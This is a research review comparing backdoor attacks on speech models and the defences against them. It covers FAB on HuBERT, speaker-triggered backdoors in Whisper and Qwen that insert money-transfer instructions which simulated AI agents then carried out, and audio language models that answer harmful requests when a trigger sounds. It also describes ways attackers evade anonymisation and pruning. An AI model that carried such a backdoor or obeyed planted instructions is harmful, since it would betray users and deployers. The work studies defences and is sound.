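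Other pre-trained models produce text, which a person or another program may then act on. Krčo and colleagues made Whisper-medium add an instruction to transfer money whenever a particular person spoke. The instruction appeared in the transcripts of 93.2% of that person's recordings. Four AI agents given these altered transcripts in a simulated environment made the transfer in 47.9% to 82.3% of cases, depending on the agent.

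### A backdoor with no target output

Yun and colleagues call their attack on foundation models FAB. They used a version of HuBERT with 12 transformer layers and 95 million parameters. They trained it to produce the same fixed vector at one of its middle layers for any recording that contained a siren, and to keep producing useful representations for clean speech. When a siren is present, later layers receive almost no information about the original speech.

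They tested nine tasks, including the five below. The last column shows how much the siren disturbs a model without a backdoor.

| Task and measure | Backdoored, clean speech | Backdoored, with siren | No backdoor, with siren |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription, word error rate | 11.4% | 98.4% | 14.4% |
| Spoken commands, accuracy | 94.3% | 28.0% | 93.3% |
| Speaker identification, accuracy | 76.9% | 0.7% | 79.1% |
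| Speaker verification, equal error rate | 5.5% | 31.3% | 6.1% |
| Emotion recognition, accuracy | 61.3% | 34.7% | 61.2% |

One backdoor damaged every task, but a developer who tested only clean speech would have had little reason to suspect it. The clearest sign was in speaker identification, where HuBERT scored 81.9% on clean recordings without the backdoor and five points lower with it.

HuBERT without a backdoor has a transcription error of 14.4% with the siren, and a repaired model should be compared with that figure. Even a perfect repair would not bring the error down to 11.4%, because the siren also makes some words harder to recognise.

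### Pruning neurons and deleting frames

Yun and colleagues tested fine-pruning and frame filtering on the transcription model. Frame filtering deletes a fixed share of each recording's frames, which is meant to disrupt the trigger more than the speech.

| Defence | Share removed | Word error rate, clean speech | Word error rate, with siren |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 11.4% | 98.4% |
| Fine-pruning | 20% | 13.9% | 97.2% |
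| Fine-pruning | 40% | 17.9% | 85.6% |
| Fine-pruning | 60% | 23.4% | 37.3% |
| Frame filtering | 10% | 12.9% | 98.4% |
| Frame filtering | 20% | 17.8% | 98.6% |
| Frame filtering | 30% | 39.7% | 99.1% |
| Frame filtering | 40% | 83.2% | 99.7% |

Pruning 60% removed much of the backdoor but doubled the errors on clean speech. A defender can't see how much of the backdoor remains. If they stopped pruning once clean performance had worsened by about four points, as Liu and colleagues did in 2018, they would stop somewhere between 20% and 40%, with the backdoor almost intact.

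The researchers don't make clear which neurons they pruned. They cite the original method, which removes the neurons least active on clean data, but describe it as removing "the most trigger-sensitive neurons", which can't be found without the trigger. If they ranked neurons by their response to the siren, the defence failed even with information that a real defender lacks. If they used the original rule, the table is a fairer test of what a defender could do. They also describe the pruning rate as a share of neurons in one place and of weights in another.

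The original rule may suit HuBERT poorly because, like an LSTM, HuBERT has no clear equivalent of a dormant neuron. Its activation function, GELU, gives small negative outputs instead of zero. The paper doesn't say whether the researchers fine-tuned the model again after pruning, which might have recovered some of the lost performance.

Frame filtering failed completely. It deletes speech and siren alike, and the remaining frames probably contain enough of the siren to activate the backdoor. The kind of speech enhancement that Sun and colleagues used would suit this trigger better, but Yun and colleagues did not test it.

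Another of their experiments suggests that even partial removal could help. They planted a backdoor whose trigger was a beep followed by a bark. The full sequence raised the word error rate to 81.9%, while either sound alone, or the two in reverse order, left it below 15%. A filter that removed one of the sounds would disable this backdoor, but such a trigger would be harder to find by searching for a single short sound.

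### Why the researchers set image defences aside

Defences for pre-trained models exist, mainly for images and text. Yun and colleagues considered some of them and judged them unsuitable. They say these defences assume a backdoor that targets a specific class, whereas FAB targets a fixed vector in a middle layer. They also point out that image triggers often replace part of a picture, while a siren is added to the speech.

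The first objection doesn't fit one of the defences they cite. Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, introduced DECREE, which needs no classes or labels. It looks for the smallest trigger that makes the representations of all inputs alike:

minimise the size of the trigger, while keeping the average similarity between triggered inputs above a threshold

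Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between two representations, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. In one backdoored image model, the average similarity between different pictures was 0.24 without the trigger and 0.99 with it. In a clean model, adding the same trigger raised the average only from 0.22 to 0.29. FAB also makes triggered inputs alike, so it should leave the kind of evidence DECREE looks for.

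The objection is stronger for *SSL-Cleanse*, by Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2023). It works much like Neural Cleanse, but uses clusters of clean representations instead of classes. It detected backdoors in 82.2% of cases on a 100-class photograph dataset. FAB's fixed vector does not have to lie near any cluster of ordinary speech, so this search could miss it.

Although adding a sound differs from replacing part of the input, a defender could search for an added sound and compare the representations at each layer. Nobody appears to have tried this on FAB. A siren may also be too long or loud for a method that looks for small triggers to detect.

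A defender could instead run Neural Cleanse on the adapted model, but this is unreliable. Feng and colleagues planted a backdoor in an image model that made it represent triggered pictures much like a picture of the digit one, then trained three classifiers on top. Neural Cleanse gave the classifier that recognised digits an anomaly index of 2.18, just above the threshold of 2. The other two classifiers, which had no class for the digit one, scored below the threshold, at 1.23 and 1.49.

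### When fine-tuning costs as much as it saves

Ordinary fine-tuning does not remove FAB. The transcription models in the tests above had already gone through 25,000 updates on 10 hours of labelled speech, which is how Yun and colleagues normally adapted HuBERT. They then tried much longer training of the whole network, with 80,000 updates and four batches of recordings per update:

(80,000 × 4) ÷ 25,000 = 12.8 times the usual training

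With at least 80 hours of labelled speech, this reduced the word error rate on triggered recordings to below 20%, close to the 14.4% for a model without a backdoor. Longer training on more speech would probably have reduced the rate for the model without a backdoor too.

The attacker can make the repair harder by using more unlabelled speech to plant the backdoor. FAB originally used about 115 hours. Increasing this to 200 hours restored some of the attack's strength against defenders with up to 60 hours of labelled speech, but the defence still worked when defenders had more.

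Eighty hours of labelled speech is easy to find for English transcription but may not exist for a language with few transcribed recordings, and that shortage is a common reason to use a pre-trained model. Yun and colleagues acknowledge that training at this scale may make the pre-trained model unnecessary.

For tasks such as speaker verification, developers usually leave the foundation model's weights fixed and train only a small network on top. This reduces the computation needed for adaptation, but it can't repair the fixed weights. The researchers tested longer training only on transcription because other tasks lack enough labelled data and developers seldom train the whole network for them. It is unknown whether a model repaired for transcription would also be safe to adapt to another task.

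A defender might avoid needing labels by continuing the original pre-training on trusted, unlabelled speech, but the paper does not test this. In FAB, the attacker alters a genuine public model and republishes it, so the easiest precaution is to download the weights from the original publisher and check that the file matches. This doesn't help if the original publisher is the attacker.

### Backdoors activated by one person's voice

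Fine-tuning was much more effective against the speaker-activated backdoors in Whisper. Krčo and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored versions of Whisper-medium and Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, a multimodal model that passes audio through an encoder to a language model. They used clean speech from VoxCeleb or VoxPopuli, which contains European Parliament recordings. The table shows how often the target's voice still activated the backdoor.

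| Model | Target | Before | After VoxPopuli | After VoxCeleb without the target | After VoxCeleb with the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | Dev Patel | 55.4% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Whisper-medium | Naomi Watts | 66.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | Dev Patel | 41.8% | 19.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | Naomi Watts | 50.9% | 45.7% | 30.2% | 0.0% |

A developer who adapts Whisper to a new kind of speech may remove the backdoor without knowing it was there, but the backdoor remains if the downloaded model is used unchanged. On the Qwen model, the researchers found that the average success rate fell from 46.5% to 32.5% after training on VoxPopuli. Only training on the target's own correctly transcribed speech removed both backdoors, and a defender who doesn't know the target can't be sure of including that speech.

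Krčo and colleagues do not explain why the Qwen backdoors lasted longer. They say that the cause of the difference between the two speakers is unclear and that a larger set of targets would be needed to investigate it. There are several possible explanations for the difference between the models:

- **Amount of training:** The paper does not give the learning rate or number of steps for the clean fine-tuning. The same training may also have changed the larger Qwen model less.
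- **Location of the backdoor:** In Whisper, the researchers traced the backdoor to the late encoder layers. When they copied one such layer into a model that had not responded to 16 recordings of the target, it responded to 12 of them. In the Qwen model, the language model may have learned part of the link between the voice and the output, and clean transcription may disturb it less.
- **Breadth of the backdoor:** The Qwen backdoor, when aimed at Judi Dench, also produced the attacker's phrase for 26.12% of clean recordings in FLEURS, another speech collection. The corresponding figure for Whisper was zero. A response spread over many voices and prompts might be harder to remove.

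The last explanation has a weakness. If the backdoor also responds to other people, clean recordings of those people should help to correct it.

There is some evidence from text models that language models retain backdoors. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a model that reveals its hidden instructions when its input reaches a certain length. After the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated news-classification task, the attack still worked about 40% of the time, and normal accuracy was almost the same as for a model without the backdoor. But the trigger and task were very different from those used with Qwen, so this result can't show what happened there.

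Voice anonymisation can defend a model without changing it. One method, McAdams, alters the frequencies that make a voice distinctive. It reduced the success of the Qwen backdoors to 9.6% for Dev Patel and 12.9% for Naomi Watts. Another, ASR-BN, transcribes the speech and generates a new recording in a different voice, which reduced success to 0.6% and zero respectively. However, a defender with a trustworthy transcription system for that step could often use its transcript instead of the suspect model.

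An attacker who expects anonymisation can prepare for it by including anonymised recordings of the target in the poisoned data. When Krčo and colleagues did this, both anonymisation methods failed, and the Qwen backdoors worked at least 90.4% of the time after McAdams and 84.2% after ASR-BN.

### How a backdoor passes through a speech language model

Multimodal models such as Qwen2.5-Omni combine parts that may come from different sources. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues, 2025, presented at the Interspeech conference in 2026) tests which of these parts can carry a backdoor. The system studied had an audio encoder based on WavLM, the language model TinyLlama and a small connector that translated the encoder's output for the language model. The trigger was a typewriter click. For transcription, the researchers had to repeat it throughout the recording.

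When the whole system was trained on poisoned data, the attack succeeded 99.2% of the time on transcription and 93.7% on emotion recognition. The researchers then trained only one part on poisoned data and took the other two from a clean system. In a separate experiment, they took one part from the backdoored system, kept it fixed and trained the other two on clean data.

| Part | Only this part learns from poisoned data: transcription / emotion | Only this part is reused from the backdoored system: transcription / emotion |
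|---|---|---|
| Audio encoder | 95.9% / 90.1% | 0.0% / 63.5% |
| Connector | 59.0% / 85.3% | 0.0% / 19.1% |
| Language model | 0.0% / 57.1% | 0.0% / 17.2% |

The encoder was the most dangerous part to reuse, but even its transcription backdoor disappeared when the rest of the system was trained on clean speech. The lowest emotion-recognition figures may partly reflect ordinary mistakes, because the system often chose the wrong one of six emotions.

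Fortier and colleagues compared the representations of the same recording with and without the trigger to see where the backdoor disappeared. For transcription, the cosine similarity was 0.62 after the poisoned encoder and almost 1 after the cleanly trained connector, so the connector had nearly erased the difference. For emotion, the similarity after the connector was 0.93, so some of the trigger's effect remained.

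They hypothesise that training on clean data erases a backdoor more easily when the attacker's output clearly conflicts with the correct one. A fixed malicious sentence is plainly the wrong transcript, whereas labelling a frightened voice as angry is a plausible mistake.

FAB also reuses a poisoned encoder, but unlike the backdoor in these results, it survives ordinary adaptation, probably because its trigger affects the speech differently. The typewriter click changed the representation but left enough information about the words for a new connector to recover them. FAB replaces the representation with a fixed vector, so no connector can recover the words. A developer therefore can't rely on a cleanly trained connector to make a downloaded encoder safe.

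The experiments also bear on Qwen's resistance to fine-tuning. TinyLlama could not learn the transcription backdoor by itself, which seems to be evidence against a language model storing the link. But a language model might still learn to respond to a voice, because speech encoders often preserve the speaker's identity, whereas there is little reason to expect a clean encoder to preserve a typewriter click.

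Fortier and colleagues tested only one defence, activation clustering, which screens training data for poisoned recordings. It sorts the encoder's representations of recordings with the target label into two groups, on the assumption that one will contain the poisoned examples. It failed on all four tasks they tried. The groups mostly separated men from women, because the speaker's gender affected the representations more than the trigger did.

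The method put the poisoned recordings into a single group on every task when it used four groups instead of two. But the researchers found the number four by trial and error, and a defender would also have to work out which group was poisoned. The method requires the poisoned training data.

### Mixing in weights from a clean model

Developers of pre-trained models have a clean version of the model from before its adaptation, which owners of small classifiers usually lack. A defence called Fine-Mixing combines the clean version's weights with those of the suspect model. In *Hidden in the Noise*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested Fine-Mixing on three audio language models, Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o. They also tested voice activity detection.

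The models were supposed to refuse harmful spoken requests, but answered them when the trigger was present. Clean accuracy here is the share of trigger-free harmful requests that the models refused. The table gives average attack success across the three models.

| Trigger | No defence | Voice activity detection | Fine-Mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background noise | 88.7% | 1.3% | 30.9% |
| Changed speed | 100% | 83.3% | 60.7% |
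| Emotion | 100% | 76.3% | 1.6% |
| Accent | 51.1% | 41.7% | 33.8% |

Voice activity detection almost eliminated the noise trigger and kept clean accuracy at or above 99.4% on the models with that backdoor. It did much less against the other triggers.

Fine-Mixing's results differed widely between models and triggers, which the averages don't show. On Qwen2-Audio, it removed the noise and emotion backdoors completely and kept clean accuracy at 100%, but the speed trigger still worked 65% of the time. On MiniCPM-o, it removed the emotion backdoor, but the noise trigger's success rate rose from 86.0% to 92.8%. Qwen2.5-Omni began to give irrelevant answers, and its clean accuracy fell to between 0.1% and 22%, depending on the backdoor, so its low attack success rates are weak evidence that the defence worked.

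Mixing is most useful when someone else adapted the model and the developer can't repeat the work. A developer who has the clean weights and trusted training data could instead adapt the clean model and discard the suspect one.

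## Whether the published tests can be compared

Most of these tests come from researchers who want existing defences to fail against their new attack, or want their new defence to beat its rivals. This can bias the results without any dishonesty, because the researchers choose the learning rate, the pruning rate and the definition of success, and they usually put more work into their own method.

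### What attack papers and defence papers can show

When a backdoor survives a defence in an attack paper, the result applies only to the settings tested. Better settings might have removed the backdoor, but the attack's inventors have little reason to look for them. Early papers often tested no defence. *FlowMur* (2023), which introduced the attack of that name, compares earlier papers on attacks that use one trigger for every recording. Only two of those papers had tried to repair the model, one by fine-tuning and the other by fine-pruning.

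Researchers can draw opposite conclusions about a defence from similar attack success rates. When Cai and colleagues fine-tuned their backdoored models, attack success fell by about half, to just above 45%, and they concluded that their attacks largely resist fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues call their own method, GN-FT, effective against all the attacks they tried, although the FlowMur attack still succeeded 42.40% of the time on one of their repaired models. They acknowledge that GN-FT was weaker in that case.

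*Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020), an image paper, reports that Neural Cleanse gave its attack a higher anomaly index than the two older attacks on a dataset of faces, which means that it was easier to detect. The paper still describes the attack as more resistant, because the triggers that Neural Cleanse reconstructed looked meaningless. But a defender who only wanted to know whether to reject the model would use the anomaly index, and by that measure the attack was less resistant.

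Defence papers can show that a new method removes certain backdoors, but their results for rival methods are less reliable. For example, Zhou and colleagues don't say when they stopped pruning, so their poor results for fine-pruning may partly reflect a badly chosen stopping point.

Results that go against the researchers' interests deserve more weight. Yun and colleagues found that long fine-tuning largely defeats their own attack on HuBERT. Krčo and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning removes their backdoor from Whisper, and concluded that the backdoor threatens only models "deployed as shipped".

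### Pruning against PBSM

Three groups have tested pruning against PBSM, the attack based on raised pitch. Zhou and colleagues tested two networks, so there are four results.

| | Cai and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues, KWT | Zhou and colleagues, EAT | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Ten commands | Ten commands | Ten commands | Ten speakers |
| Network | ResNet-18 | Transformer | Convolutional and transformer layers | Small convolutional network |
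| Training data poisoned | 1% | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Defender's recordings | Amount not given for pruning | 5% of clean training data | 5% of clean training data | May include triggered recordings |
| Fine-tuning after pruning | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stopping rule | None, full curve shown | Not given | Not given | Threshold on attack success in the full method |
| Attack success | Falls about as much as clean accuracy | 92.20% → 17.17% | 100% → 0% | 88.29% → 79.43% |
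| Clean accuracy | Falls sharply with heavy pruning | 91.47% → 71.41% | 95.60% → 10.09% | Stays above 92% |

In the KWT column, pruning appears to remove most of the backdoor but greatly reduce recognition accuracy, while in the last column it appears to remove very little of the backdoor and barely affect accuracy. The EAT result is not useful for judging whether pruning removes the backdoor, because the recogniser was reduced to guessing. All three groups present their results as evidence that pruning is inadequate, but it failed in a different way in each test.

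The stopping rule could account for much of the disagreement. If Zhou and colleagues had pruned KWT less, they might have got a result like that of Sun and colleagues. The ResNet-18 test also left out fine-tuning, so it tested only half the defence. Because the tests differ in so many ways, we can't work out how much the network or the poisoning rate contributed.

Even the attack may differ between papers. Cai and colleagues raised the pitch by five semitones. When they used a pitch change alone as the trigger on ResNet-18, attack success was 33.61% with a one-semitone shift and 89.35% with a seven-semitone shift. Zhou and colleagues don't specify their shift, so their version of PBSM may be a stronger or weaker trigger than Cai's.

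Reports of how PBSM sounds also conflict. Cai and colleagues asked ten people to listen to five PBSM recordings, and the listeners judged the speech natural 98% of the time. Xiong and colleagues, who were promoting a rival attack, found that PBSM badly degraded speech according to an automatic quality predictor. Listeners and software may judge quality differently, but the two research teams may also have produced noticeably different recordings.

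Datasets with the same name can differ between papers. Cai and colleagues used two sets of recordings from Speech Commands, one with 23,726 recordings of ten words and the other with 64,721 recordings of 30 words. *Pmeta-TLA* gives a total of 65,000 for ten words, which may be a mistake because it is so close to the 30-word figure. The target word can also affect the results. Huang and colleagues found that their attack succeeded 89.6% of the time when the target was "left" but 78.9% when it was "no". Cai and colleagues used "left" and Zhou and colleagues used "up", although Cai and colleagues found that the target made little difference to PBSM.

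### BackdoorMBTI and two more defences

A shared toolkit could remove many of these differences. Yu and colleagues built BackdoorMBTI so that researchers could poison data, train models and run defences on images, text and sound with the same software. The original version had 11 datasets, 17 attacks and seven defences. A later update increased the toolkit's models to 22, including the x-vector speaker network and HuBERT.

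BackdoorMBTI's documentation lists six defences for audio: STRIP, activation clustering, fine-tuning, fine-pruning, anti-backdoor learning and channel-Lipschitz pruning. It lists Neural Cleanse, FreeEagle and the meta neural analysis detector for images only. The meta neural analysis researchers tested both their detector and Neural Cleanse on spoken commands in 2019, so the documentation shows only what the toolkit can run.

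**Anti-backdoor learning** is for defenders who have the poisoned training data and can train the model themselves. It assumes that a network learns a trigger faster than it learns the real task, because the trigger is the same easy clue in every poisoned example. The defender proceeds in three steps:

1. Train for a short time, with a modified loss that stops the error on ordinary examples from falling too low.
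2. Set aside the examples with the lowest error, typically 1% of the data, as probably poisoned.
3. Train on the rest, then train the model to make more errors on the examples set aside.

With 13,600 training recordings, the defender would set aside 136. If the attacker had poisoned 10% of the training recordings, the 136 would include at most a tenth of the poisoned ones, but the last step can still work because all the poisoned recordings share the same trigger. The method should work better against a fixed tone than against a slight change of pitch, which a network may learn no faster than the words themselves. Clear recordings of easy words could also end up among the 136.

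**Channel-Lipschitz pruning** needs no data at all. It assumes that a channel involved in a backdoor is unusually sensitive, because it has to turn a small trigger into a large effect on the output. The defender calculates an upper limit on how much each channel can magnify a change in its input, using only the network's weights and normalisation settings. A channel is pruned if

sensitivity limit > layer's mean + *u* × layer's standard deviation

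where *u* is often 3. If the mean is 2.0 and the standard deviation 0.4, the defender removes every channel above 3.2. This would help someone who has downloaded a model but has no trusted speech, though they couldn't check afterwards whether it still worked. A faint tone fits the assumption well. Raising the pitch changes most of the spectrogram, so a network could detect it without an especially sensitive channel. The method was designed for convolutional networks, and defenders would have to adapt it for LSTMs and transformers.

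Yu and colleagues have published only some of their results on the project's website. They list further experiments on the effects of the poisoning rate, the original model's accuracy and the noise level, which would help explain disagreements like the one over PBSM. Sound is also a small part of the project. Of the 19 attacks they announced in December 2024, nine were for images and one was for audio alone.

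### The same defence on images and sound

To find out whether an image defence also works on sound, researchers need to test it on both. Readers can compare the benchmark's fine-tuning results on spoken words with those of Zhou and colleagues, and with the photograph tests by Lin and colleagues. Each cell gives attack success before and after fine-tuning.

| Trigger | Photographs | Spoken words |
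|---|---|---|
| Patch or block in a fixed place | 95.03% → 1.48% (Lin and colleagues) | 99.27% → 99.38% (Zhou and colleagues) |
| Fixed pattern blended into the whole input | 99.92% → 96.11% (Lin and colleagues) | 95.64% → 0.26% (Yu and colleagues) |

Fine-tuning looks useless for sound in the first row, but far more effective for sound than for images in the second. The first comparison is somewhat better matched, since two researchers worked on both papers and both papers gave the defender 5% of the training data. But the two audio results come from different research groups, which used different networks and word lists, so the reversal may be due more to training settings than to sound.

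Comparisons within a single paper are more reliable. In their 2018 study, Liu and colleagues pruned three kinds of model, stopping each time once clean accuracy had dropped slightly. Attack success fell from 99% to zero for faces, from 77% to 13% for spoken digits and from 98% to 35% for road signs. Pruning therefore worked better on speech than on one of the two image tasks. Similarly, in the 2019 tests of Neural Cleanse, the defence worked about as well on spoken commands as on handwritten digits, and much better than on photographs.

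Each study used different networks for different tasks, and the audio triggers were simple fixed patterns. The studies still show that results can vary as much between two image tasks as between images and sound. A poor result on a voice model is therefore weak evidence of a problem with audio unless the researchers also report a comparable image test.

### What researchers rarely test

**Speaker verification with unseen speakers** is much harder to evaluate than identification. Huang and colleagues describe one of their tasks as speaker verification, but they report accuracy on a fixed set of 50 speakers, which is identification. *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* tests people who were not in the training data. The attacker adds a trigger to other people's recordings and labels them as a training speaker whose voice resembles the victim's, hoping the system will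 accept triggered speech as the victim's.

In one experiment, the researchers reused a model with 20 backdoors and looked for the most similar victim for each. Most attacks succeeded less than 20% of the time. When they instead chose the 20 most similar pairs of speakers before poisoning the data, several attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time at cosine similarities above 0.80, though others still failed. For most enrolled speakers, the closest training speaker had a similarity of only 0.50 to 0.70.

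The paper doesn't test any defences. A fair test would have to use the same pairs before and after applying the defence, because the choice of pairs can change how often the attack succeeds more than many defences do. It would also have to reset the threshold for accepting a speaker, since fine-tuning may shift all the similarity scores.

Only a few tests cover full transcription, and most of them use large pre-trained models. The GN-FT paper's title includes "Automatic Speech Recognition", but its models choose from a list of 10 or 30 words. This doesn't show that the same repair would work on a model that transcribes whole sentences, where a small amount of damage may cause many wrong words.

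Attackers who know the defence are also uncommon in these studies. In 2018, Liu and colleagues designed a backdoor to survive pruning, and Krčo and colleagues prepared theirs for voice anonymisation. The attackers in the GN-FT tests, however, poison randomly chosen recordings and do not try to evade the repair. GN-FT relies on large gradients in the backdoor's neurons, so it needs testing against an attacker who deliberately keeps those gradients small.

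*Pmeta-TLA* lets the attacker change the training procedure, whereas Cai and colleagues allow changes only to the data. The extra control makes it easier to plant several backdoors and add new ones later, but an attacker could use it without considering any particular defence, so testing a defence against such an attacker isn't the same as testing it against one who is trying to evade it.

The lack of tests that play triggers aloud to a repaired model may be the largest gap for anyone protecting a real device. Cai and colleagues played triggered recordings through computer speakers to a phone half a metre away, but with no defence in place. Attack success across four networks averaged 53% for PBSM and 80% for VSVC. The researchers suggest that the phone failed to capture PBSM's high-pitched sound properly.

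Researchers cannot estimate the combined effect of playback and repair by multiplying two success rates. Suppose a trigger works 50% of the time through the air and 40% of the time after a repair. If the same recordings survive both, the attack may still work 40% of the time. If playback weakens the part of the trigger that the repaired model still responds to, the attack may never work. Researchers would have to play the recordings to the repaired model to measure the combined rate.

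### A fairer test

A useful comparison could start by training ResNet-18 on a ten-class task in each domain, such as ten spoken commands for speech and CIFAR-10 for images. In each domain, researchers would plant one additive trigger, such as a faint fixed pattern, and one transformation trigger, such as a change of pitch for speech or a photographic filter for images. They would poison the same share of the data and adjust the triggers until attack success was similar before repairing any model.

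Five training runs for each combination would require 20 backdoored models. Another ten clean models, five per domain, would show how often the trigger produces the target label without a backdoor. This control matters for attacks like FlowMur and JingleBack, whose triggers may cause errors even in a clean recogniser.

The researchers running the defences should not have the triggers. *EmoBack* shows why, because its best pruning setting stood out only when the researchers measured attack success, which requires the triggers. Those running the defences should receive the same amount of clean data in each domain, use part of it for the repair and keep the rest for checking accuracy. They should also try the same number of settings for every defence.

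The main result would be attack success at a fixed loss of clean accuracy. The invented figures below show how much the choice of stopping point can matter for a single model.

| Neurons pruned | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 99% |
| 40% | 94% | 98% |
| 60% | 92% | 70% |
| 80% | 88% | 20% |
| 90% | 50% | 5% |

A defender who accepts a loss of two points would stop pruning at 40% and leave the backdoor almost intact. If the acceptable loss were four points, attack success would be 70%, and at eight points it would be 20%. Researchers should set the acceptable loss in advance and always choose the heaviest pruning that stays within it. Choosing the row with the lowest attack success would require knowing the trigger.

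This measure would make the results for PBSM on KWT easier to compare. Fine-pruning and GN-FT reduced attack success to almost the same level, 17.17% and 17.30%, but fine-pruning lowered clean accuracy by 20 points and GN-FT by only seven. If Zhou and colleagues had stopped pruning after a seven-point loss, we would know which method removed more of the backdoor for the same loss of clean accuracy.

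The allowance can't be too small, because the defender has to measure the loss on few recordings. Five per cent of a training set of 13,600 is 680 recordings. If the defender keeps half of them for checking, a measured accuracy of 94% has a standard error of

√(0.94 × 0.06 ÷ 340) ≈ 1.3 percentage points

Comparing the same recordings before and after the repair reduces this uncertainty, but a limit of four or five points would still be more practical than a limit of one point. Researchers should also report the spread across the five training runs, so readers can tell a real difference between defences from an unusually good or bad run.

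Once they have these results, the researchers could give a new attacker full details of the best defence and let that attacker train another set of voice models. They could then repair those models and play the triggered recordings to them through a loudspeaker.
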